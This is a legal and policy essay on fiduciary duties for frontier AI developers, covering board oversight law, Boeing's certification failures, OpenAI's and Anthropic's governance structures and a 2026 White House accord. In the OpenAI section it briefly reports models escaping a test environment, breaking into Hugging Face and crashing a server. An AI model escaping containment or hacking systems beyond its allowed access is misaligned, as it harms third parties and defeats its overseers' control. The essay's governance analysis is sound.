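The public is largely unable to inspect AI developers' work, since developers publish little about their tests. But the public cannot inspect reactors or medicines either, and legislatures responded to that problem with licences and inspectors. The public's inability to inspect therefore supports some special duty, but does not show that the duty should be fiduciary. A fiduciary duty would help most with information that no inspector knows to ask for, such as worrying results from an abandoned experiment.

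Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. This supports the premise about discretion. But ARI (2026) also reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria and that three states had passed frontier safety laws, so developers' discretion is still wide but no longer complete.

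Even complete discretion would not make developers fiduciaries. The owner of a chemical plant makes decisions that could kill its neighbours, and courts require it to take reasonable care but do not expect it to put the neighbours' interests above its own. The public never entrusted its safety to AI companies the way a client entrusts money to a trustee. A company might itself undertake to put the public's interests first. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but a court could easily treat this as an aspiration.

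Benthall and Shekman give the usual reasoning behind the premise about rules. When nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, broad duties fill the gaps, and a court can review the expert's conduct afterwards. AI developers do face situations that no rule-writer anticipated, but "reasonable care" and Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" are also flexible standards, and neither is fiduciary. A developer has no contract with a bystander, so there are no gaps to fill. Reviewing a developer's conduct afterwards is also poor protection against a pandemic.

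Together, the premises justify imposing a flexible duty on companies that know more than anyone else about a danger. They do not explain why the duty should include loyalty, or to whom the developer would owe it.

### Information fiduciaries and their critics

Earlier scholars faced the same difficulty when they tried to extend fiduciary law to technology companies. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, introduced the idea of an *information fiduciary* in 2014 and developed it in a longer article (Balkin, 2015). *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes his definition, which covers people and businesses that take on special duties about the information they obtain through a relationship. On this view, Facebook and Google would owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers do. In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill along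 these lines.

Khan and Pozen (2019) argued against the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. In their introduction to a symposium on the essay, they listed several differences between Facebook and a doctor. Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from advertising that users mostly do not want. Facebook provides a communications network rather than expert advice for each individual. Patients broadly understand what they are agreeing to, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know it collected data to classify their interests.

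Khan and Pozen's broadest objection is political. They think the harm comes mainly from Facebook's business model and market dominance, and they fear that calling the company a fiduciary would make people complacent and displace stronger regulation.

Some of these objections are weaker against AI developers. A chatbot does give individual advice, often on medical or legal questions, and a company that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to work against its users than one that earns it from advertising. The concern about complacency is stronger, because a regulator that accepted a developer's promise of loyalty instead of a safety case would have less to examine, while the developer would have the same incentive to release its model.

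William Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), agrees that the information fiduciary never took hold in law. He argues that this was because it was aimed at digital platforms, which lacked a defined purpose, real delegation by users and the kind of trust that leaves people vulnerable, whereas companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions. Marks proposes that courts consider how a company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation and how users relied on it. Where fiduciary duties apply, the company that deployed the system would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality, and could not use standard terms of service to avoid them.

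Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), concentrate on AI agents that act for consumers. One of their examples is a travel agent program that books a more expensive hotel because its operator has a commercial tie to the hotel, without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. They propose four obligations for the companies that build and run such agents:

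- to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent's decisions
- not to steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests
- to use the data an agent collects only for the user's task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- to get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones

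Marks thinks courts can start now, using their ordinary method for identifying new fiduciaries. Genasci Smith and colleagues think a statute or regulation is necessary, because agency law requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions, and a user does not control the developer. The record favours their caution, since LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* observed during the earlier debate that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary. It considered the idea valuable as a model for legislation.

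### A user is not the public

None of these proposals would solve the problem in the hypothetical case. The person who wants help with a biological weapon is a user, while the people at risk are mostly strangers who may never have used the model, so a duty of loyalty to each user would not protect them. Such a duty would not oblige the developer to help the attacker, just as a lawyer's loyalty to a client does not extend to helping with a crime. But that limit comes from criminal law and professional rules, not from loyalty to the victims.

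Lange's account covers only relationships with particular users who come to rely on an assistant, and he says it may not cover models that people download and run themselves. Marks likewise says that the duties arise from a specific deployment, and that the company does not owe them to its users at large. Boine wants fiduciary principles to protect society as well as users, but an analogy with doctors is not enough to justify extending a duty from a known beneficiary to everybody.

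Courts have sometimes protected outsiders by adding a second duty to the fiduciary's duty of loyalty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist still owed loyalty to the patient, but also owed the victim ordinary care. The case involved one identifiable victim, whereas a pandemic could harm anyone. Still, it suggests that a developer's obligation to bystanders fits a demanding duty of care better than a duty of loyalty.

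### An oath for AI engineers

Another approach places the duty on individuals. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes that AI engineers should need a licence to build commercial products, as doctors need one to practise. Engineers would train to common standards, follow a code of ethics and risk losing their livelihood for malpractice. They would also be liable to third parties harmed by their work, a liability that professionals cannot remove by contract. This avoids the problem of the missing beneficiary, because a profession can owe duties to the public without treating every member of it as a client.

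Sharma's most useful example is the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved a dangerous design change and assumed that a colleague would check it. He argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The disciplinary committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers ruled that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product.

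In the invented case, a named engineer would have to certify that the volunteer trial could have detected a dangerous model. She might well refuse, and could point to her licence if her employer pressed her. But Sharma also wants to protect engineers who follow customary practice, so a weak trial could pass if most of the profession ran similar ones, as it could under "reasonable care".

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, finds little agreement on what AI developers' duties should contain. He prefers strict liability for now, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, with a professional standard possibly following later. Sharma replies that the field needs a profession to develop standards because it is immature. The history she recounts gives some reason to doubt that those standards would come before serious harm, since accountants raised theirs after financial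 crises and American doctors after a wave of malpractice suits.

### Competing interests and investors

A developer that owed loyalty to the public would have to weigh conflicting interests. A patient may need a medicine that the model could help to discover, while someone with no use for AI may object to any added risk. Trustees face a smaller version of this problem under the *duty of impartiality*. Benthall and Shekman explain that a trustee with several beneficiaries need not treat them all equally, but must not let self-interest or favouritism affect the balance. This duty would rule out a release that the developer chose for the sake of its own profit, but it would not determine the right balance between the public's interests.

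It is still odd to ask a company to weigh the lives and interests of billions of people. OpenAI itself argued in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, published in June 2026, that representative government, not private companies alone, should decide how society manages frontier AI risks. A more modest duty would avoid much of the difficulty. The government would set the risk threshold, and the developer would owe loyalty and candour only when gathering and reporting the evidence. In the invented case, people share an interest in knowing whether the volunteer trial worked, even if they disagree about how much risk to accept.

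Directors' existing duties to investors are a further obstacle. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder of Meta argued that its directors should consider the harm the company did to the wider economy, because most investors also own shares in many other companies. The Delaware courts rejected the claim, holding that directors' duties are specific to their own company. A director who gave up profits out of concern for the public could therefore face objections from shareholders.

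Andrew Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020) that corporate law never permits directors to break other laws for profit. If a statute imposed duties on the company, its directors would have to make it comply, and they could be personally liable for deliberately ignoring those duties. He adds that financial firms already manage similar conflicts. This answer works well for a definite duty, such as reporting every failed biology test within ten days. It is less convincing for a general duty to serve humanity, because directors could interpret that duty to suit their investors without knowingly violating it. Dibadj, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, considers it almost impossibly hard for shareholders to prove the "conscious disregard" that a good faith claim requires. He also finds the duty of candour unclear about what directors must disclose and when, so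 a statute for AI would need to specify both.

### Duties to a purpose

A duty has little effect if nobody can enforce it. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private suits would be enough even for consumers, because a user whose agent steers her to a worse hotel cannot tell and loses only a little money. Private suits would work even less well for the public. Before a disaster, no individual has suffered the kind of personal injury that American federal courts require of a plaintiff. After a disaster, victims would care more about compensation, and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let them recover it without proving negligence.

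Charity law offers the best answer to the objections that a duty to the public has no identifiable beneficiary and no one who could sue to enforce it. An ordinary trust needs beneficiaries who can take the trustee to court, but a charitable trust can exist for a purpose, such as relieving poverty or protecting a forest. Its trustees owe their duties to that purpose, and a public official, usually the state attorney general in the United States, can sue to enforce them. A legislature could similarly give developers a narrow statutory purpose, such as assessing listed catastrophic risks honestly, and name an official to enforce it.

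A state attorney general can act before anything irreversible happens. In 2002, the charitable trust that funds a school for poor children in Pennsylvania planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The state's attorney general feared the sale would hurt the local town and persuaded a court to halt it, and the trustees then abandoned the plan. The same power would let an attorney general ask a court to stop an AI release.

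The Hershey case also shows the risks of giving an official this power. The attorney general was running for governor when he intervened. The share price had jumped on news of the sale and fell back when the sale collapsed, so the intervention arguably hurt the children the trust existed to help. An official with similar power over AI companies could block a safe model to win votes, or ignore a dangerous one made by a large local employer. Charity trustees are also easier to hold to a purpose than a company's directors, because they have no shareholders expecting a profit.

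The enforcer would need information as well as authority. An attorney general who did not know that half the volunteers had given up after ten minutes would have no reason to go to court, and the developer's own staff might be the only people who knew. A statute that relied on a duty of candour would therefore have to protect employees who reported a breach and let the attorney general demand the raw results of a trial before the release.

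## Have fiduciary duties made companies more careful?

The best measurements of a fiduciary duty's effects come from the American market for financial advice, where some advisers owe the duty and others sell the same products without it. Registered investment advisers owe it under federal law. Brokers, who earn commissions on what they sell, owe it only in some states, because state courts disagree about whether a broker is a fiduciary.

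### Financial advisers

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses differences between states in whether brokers are fiduciaries. It compares brokers' sales of deferred annuities, in which a customer pays an insurer now for income in retirement, in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. People in neighbouring counties tend to have similar savings and needs, so if brokers on one side sell better products, the law is a likely reason. Where brokers were fiduciaries, customers' annuities returned about 0.25 percentage points more a year, after adjusting for risk. On $100,000 growing at 3% a year, that adds about $3,300 over ten years.

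The duty could have had this effect in two ways. It could raise every firm's fixed costs for lawyers and record-keeping, which would keep some firms out of the market. It could also make bad advice more expensive to give, because a customer can bring a claim over it. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found that both mattered. In their simulations, each further tightening of the duty improved the advice. The distinction matters for AI because a duty that mainly added paperwork might drive out a small, careful developer while a large, careless one stayed in business.

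Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose payouts depend on how a set of investments performs. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities, and sales were four times as sensitive to the brokers' interests as to the investors'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor moved to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%.

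A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018, so most of this response came from firms preparing for a duty that officials never fully enforced. The rule also covered the whole country at once, which makes other causes harder to exclude than in a comparison of neighbouring counties.

Both studies suggest that a duty of loyalty changes what people sell when their pay gives them a reason to sell something worse. The developer in the invented case has a similar conflict of interest, but the harm would be harder to see. An annuity has a stated fee and a return that researchers can calculate, and customers can see their losses on a statement. If a weak volunteer trial raised the chance of a pandemic, no such record would show it. The studies measured many small, repeated losses, so they are a poor guide to whether the same duty would prevent one rare and enormous loss.

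### Directors' duty to oversee

Company directors are fiduciaries too, and a line of Delaware cases concerns what they must do about safety. It began in 1996 with *Caremark*, which involved a health-care company that had made illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try to make sure they are told about such problems.

A shareholder who sues under *Caremark* must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored its reports. In both cases the directors must have known they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, partly because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for it, and most large companies do.

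The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can take it over only if they first set out specific facts suggesting that too many directors are compromised for the board to decide fairly. Delaware judges have repeatedly called this kind of claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products in 2015 after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous food-borne bacterium. Three people died. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) sets out a shareholder's allegations that inspectors had found problems at Blue Bell's plants for years, such as condensation dripping into ice cream cartons, and that the company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The shareholder also alleged that managers knew about the tests, but the minutes of board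 meetings did not mention them. According to the allegations, the board first discussed the problem in February 2015, two days after a limited recall, and left the response to management.

A lower court dismissed the case because Blue Bell had safety manuals and inspections, and it thought the shareholder's real complaint was that these had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because these measures did not give the board a system for overseeing food safety. Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, no regular time for the subject at board meetings and no rule that managers must report test results to directors. Strine reasoned that food safety was a central concern for a company that made only ice cream.

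The opinion leaves directors free to choose how they monitor safety. Under it, a board "must make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable system (quoted by the law firm Skadden, 2019).

Later in 2019, after the Blue Bell ruling, Boeing's shareholders brought a similar case over the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Zurn (2021) let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. None of the board's committees was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, although several airlines had such committees, and a former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" it. The shareholders also plausibly claimed that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) describes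 the ruling as one of a series in which the court let such claims go forward after product-safety disasters.

The shareholders had used a Delaware law that lets investors inspect a company's records, and Boeing had given them more than 630,000 pages. Zurn inferred that evidence favourable to the directors did not exist if it was missing from those pages. That inference gives a board a strong reason to discuss safety and keep minutes. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a developer did not run a test it cannot document.

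Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which JD Supra calls "staggering". It was about 1% of the at least $22.5 billion that Boeing estimated the crashes had cost it by 2020. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families, because the claim belonged to the company. Zurn acknowledged that it might seem callous to treat Boeing and its shareholders as victims too, but the claim before the court concerned only the company's losses.

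These cases can make directors liable for inattention, but they don't set a required level of safety. Suppose the model in the invented case later helps someone cause a disaster, and the developer's shareholders sue its directors.

| What the board did about the volunteer trial | Strength of an oversight claim |
|---|---|
| Never arranged to hear about biology tests | Strong, because it had no reporting system |
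| Received a report that half the volunteers had given up, and did nothing | Strong, because it ignored a warning |
| Spent an hour discussing the trial's weaknesses, then approved release | Weak, because it made a business decision |

The third board knew the most about the danger and has the best defence. Its position would change if a statute required the expert-assisted third group, because directors may not knowingly let a company break the law.

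Boeing's later record also gives reason to doubt how much a board's attention achieves. The board created a safety committee in August 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it. The accident does not prove that the committee was useless, since there might have been more accidents without it.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

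Courts have long applied fiduciary duties to companies whose purpose is profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give their directors a different purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its 2018 charter declared a fiduciary duty to humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise billions of dollars. The nonprofit's directors kept control of the subsidiary, and the company capped investors' returns.

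In November 2023 those directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor. The board took Altman back within days, and all but one of the original directors left. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff, many of whom owned a stake in it.

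Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty as broad as OpenAI's duty to humanity can constrain anyone. He contrasts it with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case in which one of two partners in a property lease secretly took a valuable new lease for himself, and the court made him share it. That duty was owed to one partner and concerned one opportunity, and the breach was obvious. Humanity cannot sue, so enforcement of OpenAI's duty falls mainly to state attorneys general.

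In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its for-profit arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with investors' interests. This form gives the public little protection by itself. Under Delaware law, the directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of that purpose. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests, and if the company isn't listed on an exchange, they must hold at least 2% of its shares. At OpenAI, a stake that size would have cost roughly $15 billion in September 2026.

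The attorneys general obtained much more from OpenAI than the statute requires. Under the agreements, when the directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model. This is close to a charitable trustee's duty to a purpose, and the two attorneys general can enforce it.

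Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September. Its most encouraging evidence came from Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. He testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He also said nobody had resisted. He did not give details of the models or the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee prevented a dangerous release or only postponed a safe one.

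The agreements faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed cybersecurity tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

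Not For Private Gain also found weaknesses in the committee's position. Its members are part-time directors, and there was no public evidence that they had their own staff. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and it had not named one when the review appeared. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

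The campaign is not neutral, but most of these facts come from OpenAI's own disclosures. Outsiders probably cannot tell whether the decision to resume testing broke the agreement, because the agreement governs what directors may consider, and compliance therefore depends on their motives. A director who sincerely believes that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals could approve a hurried release and still be considering only the mission. The agreement could be enforced against a director who put investors' profits first, if someone could prove it, but not against one who misjudged the danger.

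OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought a private suit alleging that the company had abandoned its nonprofit commitment and breached its fiduciary duties. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*), which leaves the attorneys general as the most likely enforcers. The trial still gave the public useful evidence. Kolter described the delays under oath, and former directors testified that Altman had misled them. The directors' testimony suggests that a board with a duty to humanity may depend on honesty from the executives it supervises.

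### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, with a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its purpose. The Future of Life Institute describes the trust as five people with no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. The trust can select and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority, and the company must notify it before making certain major changes.

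A supermajority of shareholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Anthropic calls this power a "failsafe", and its full terms were not public in May 2026. Gioino adds that some board decisions need more than a simple majority, which further limits the trust's directors.

So far nobody has seen the trust and the investors in open conflict. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when its own rules did not require it to, which is the kind of caution the trust exists to protect, but there is no evidence that the trustees were involved in the decision. The trust also existed when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. Google DeepMind and Meta did the same without any such body, so the trust made no visible difference there.

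On 1 June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and it was updating the filing in November. Under Delaware's statute, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the balance between profit and purpose if they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. Once Anthropic was listed, a small pension fund that cared about safety could therefore take the directors to court. The legal standard would still be lenient, because directors comply if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that some sensible person would approve.

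A listing also brings a strict duty of accuracy towards investors. If a company sells shares with a filing that contains a materially false statement, buyers can sue it without proving bad faith or even carelessness. Anthropic's share filing, which carried more legal risk than its system card, reversed the card's claim about the pace of its AI research. This may be a sign that the duty made the company more careful.

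### Can guardians do too much?

Most critics of these arrangements expect the guardians to be too weak. The law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote after the 2023 crisis that even creative structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive, because AI companies need so much money from investors. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* made a similar argument about employees paid partly in shares, who gain more from growth than from caution. On this view, a guardian who objects to a release will face opposition from the founders, staff and investors, and will give way.

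Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that this can happen but warn of the opposite danger from "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors for the sake of a mission and answer to nobody else. No one can pay guardians according to how well they serve humanity, because nobody can measure that. Investors cannot replace them either, unless the company has something like Anthropic's failsafe. Guardians may therefore make a drastic decision that hurts investors and defeats their own purpose.

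Their leading example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created an independent board with the power to protect the brand's social mission. The board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel, because it considered those sales contrary to the mission. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the Israeli company everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently, which was the outcome the board had tried to prevent.

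Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe after its 2023 crisis. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake, Altman returned, and prominent safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. They think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another crisis. They also think the failsafe in Anthropic's trust makes a similar crisis much less likely at Anthropic, but leaves the trust less able to protect the public.

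Their evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge. They know of only three companies with such guardians, including an ice cream maker. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. The claim about safety at OpenAI depends on what would have happened otherwise, and some of those researchers might have left anyway. If Altman had misled the board, keeping him without a challenge would also have done harm.

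The 2023 crisis supports both sides of this argument. The directors went too far by dismissing the chief executive without the support they needed, and they were too weak to make the decision last. Kolter's committee has used a smaller power by delaying a model, and by his account nobody objected. An oversight body with several modest powers seems more useful than one whose main power is to dismiss the chief executive, because staff and investors are less likely to revolt over a month's delay. In the invented case, such a committee could hold up the release until the developer had added the expert-assisted group to its trial.

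Even a well-designed committee protects the public only from its own company's models. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two developers have guardians, others will rush to take the profitable opportunities they give up. They advise regulators not to count on most companies to install guardians voluntarily, at least without a failsafe that would substantially weaken the guardians. When Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI and founded AI companies, neither adopted the structure.

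## When can a regulator rely on a developer's word?

Regulators in most technical industries leave part of the checking to the companies they regulate. The companies employ more of the people who understand the product, hold most of the evidence about it and can answer in days a question that might take an agency months. Regulators have the same reasons to delegate in frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that organisations dedicated to outside evaluation of frontier models probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also describes small updates to model weights as almost weekly, which is too often for an agency to approve each one.

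A developer's word is evidence, and its strength depends on how often the developer would say the same thing after a bad result. Suppose a developer always reports a clean result after a good trial, but also does so 80% of the time after a bad one. A clean report is then only 1.25 times as likely after a good trial as after a bad one. If the 80% fell to 2%, the ratio would rise to 50. But even an honest report is no stronger evidence than the trial it describes, and the weak volunteer trial in the invented case had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

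Regulators have several ways to make companies more honest. Access to a company's records lets them check what it says. Independent reviewers lose nothing by finding a fault. Whistleblower protection lets employees safely report what the company left out, and the power to stop a release gives the company a reason to answer questions beforehand. Penalties for false statements also deter lying, but their effect depends on the chance of discovery. If hiding a bad result earns a company $500 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion before honesty pays better. If access raises that chance to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $1 billion.

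### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised Boeing to run a unit of its own employees who would judge, on the agency's behalf, whether designs met the rules. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to this unit, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The first version moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees and acted only at high speed. Boeing later let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time and act at low speed too, based on readings from a single sensor.

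Boeing did not tell the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the low-speed change. That group let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and did not require simulator training. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid that training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed it.

A US House committee investigated the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and published its report in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a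 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged. The settlement and the shareholders' suit against the directors came only after the two 737 MAX crashes.

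Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each company representative individually, and must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new design feature before delegating approval of that feature. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without the pilot. The act penalises managers who interfere with the representatives and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

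The FAA has since adjusted how much it relies on Boeing. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue the airworthiness certificates for each finished MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks.

The same system had certified many aircraft with excellent records, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The mistake was to delegate judgement about a new feature before anyone outside the company understood it. An AI regulator could accept a developer's word on routine tests and assess novel assumptions itself. In the invented case, the equivalent of Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds is the assumption that a novice who fails written exercises would also fail in a laboratory.

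### Proposals for trusting AI developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of models. Their rules might apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount, perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. California's vetoed bill would instead have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. A threshold for models also invites disputes about what counts as training, such as whether to include a run that crashed and had to restart.

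A rule for companies also covers what they do before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which a rule limited to released products would not have covered.

The main objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Ball's own framework paper estimates that algorithms improve by about 400% a year while computing also gets cheaper, so any given ability costs roughly a tenth as much after 12 months. A company with a budget well under the threshold could soon reproduce last year's most dangerous model without having any duties to the regulator. Ball answers that new dangers appear first at the frontier, where society is least prepared for them. That justifies starting with the largest companies, but the regulator would still need a rule for the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also establishes which companies bear the duties but not the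 standard of proof they would have to meet.

Ball's framework would let developers volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. These bodies would check that a developer met a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and inspection methods. Ball prefers this to a single agency partly because he doubts that a government regulator could adapt quickly enough.

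Competition could also reward leniency, because developers would choose their own inspector. Ball recognises this danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. Under the earlier figures, release made commercial sense for the hypothetical developer up to an 83% chance of danger. With full liability protection, the developer would pay no damages, so release would make commercial sense at any chance of danger. Victims of an attack by a user would also lose their claim against the company. The private body would therefore have to be strict enough to replace both the deterrent and the compensation.

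California's approach relies more on disclosure. After Governor Newsom vetoed the 2024 safety bill, he asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, adopts the principle "trust but verify". It recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders evaluate models, and that the law protect whistleblowers and good-faith researchers. The experts drew partly on the example of the tobacco industry, which knew more about the harm from smoking than it told the public.

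This approach would have helped with the 737 MAX, where the missing facts existed inside the company. But an official could verify that the hypothetical developer ran its trial exactly as reported and still have no rule for judging whether the trial was adequate. The experts declined to support or oppose any particular bill, which left the choice of standard to the legislature.

### The White House accord

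On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement. Its title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and its subtitle is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board would receive their reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

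The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". In the invented case, an auditor could confirm that the company ran its volunteer trial as planned and report no problem, even though the plan was weak. The agreement has no risk threshold or standard of proof against which an auditor could fail a model. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also provides for no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor, so the company picks its own.

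Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that nobody can enforce it in court. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Arnold & Porter notes that a company that breaks a public promise could still be sued for unfair or deceptive practices. A listed company could also face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if its conduct made the promise a material misrepresentation. Courts might eventually treat the four layers as evidence of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. These indirect effects are probably the accord's main legal force, and they give companies a reason to describe their controls vaguely.

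The companies met officials again on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, and a committee might have to review compliance with standards its company had only just adopted.

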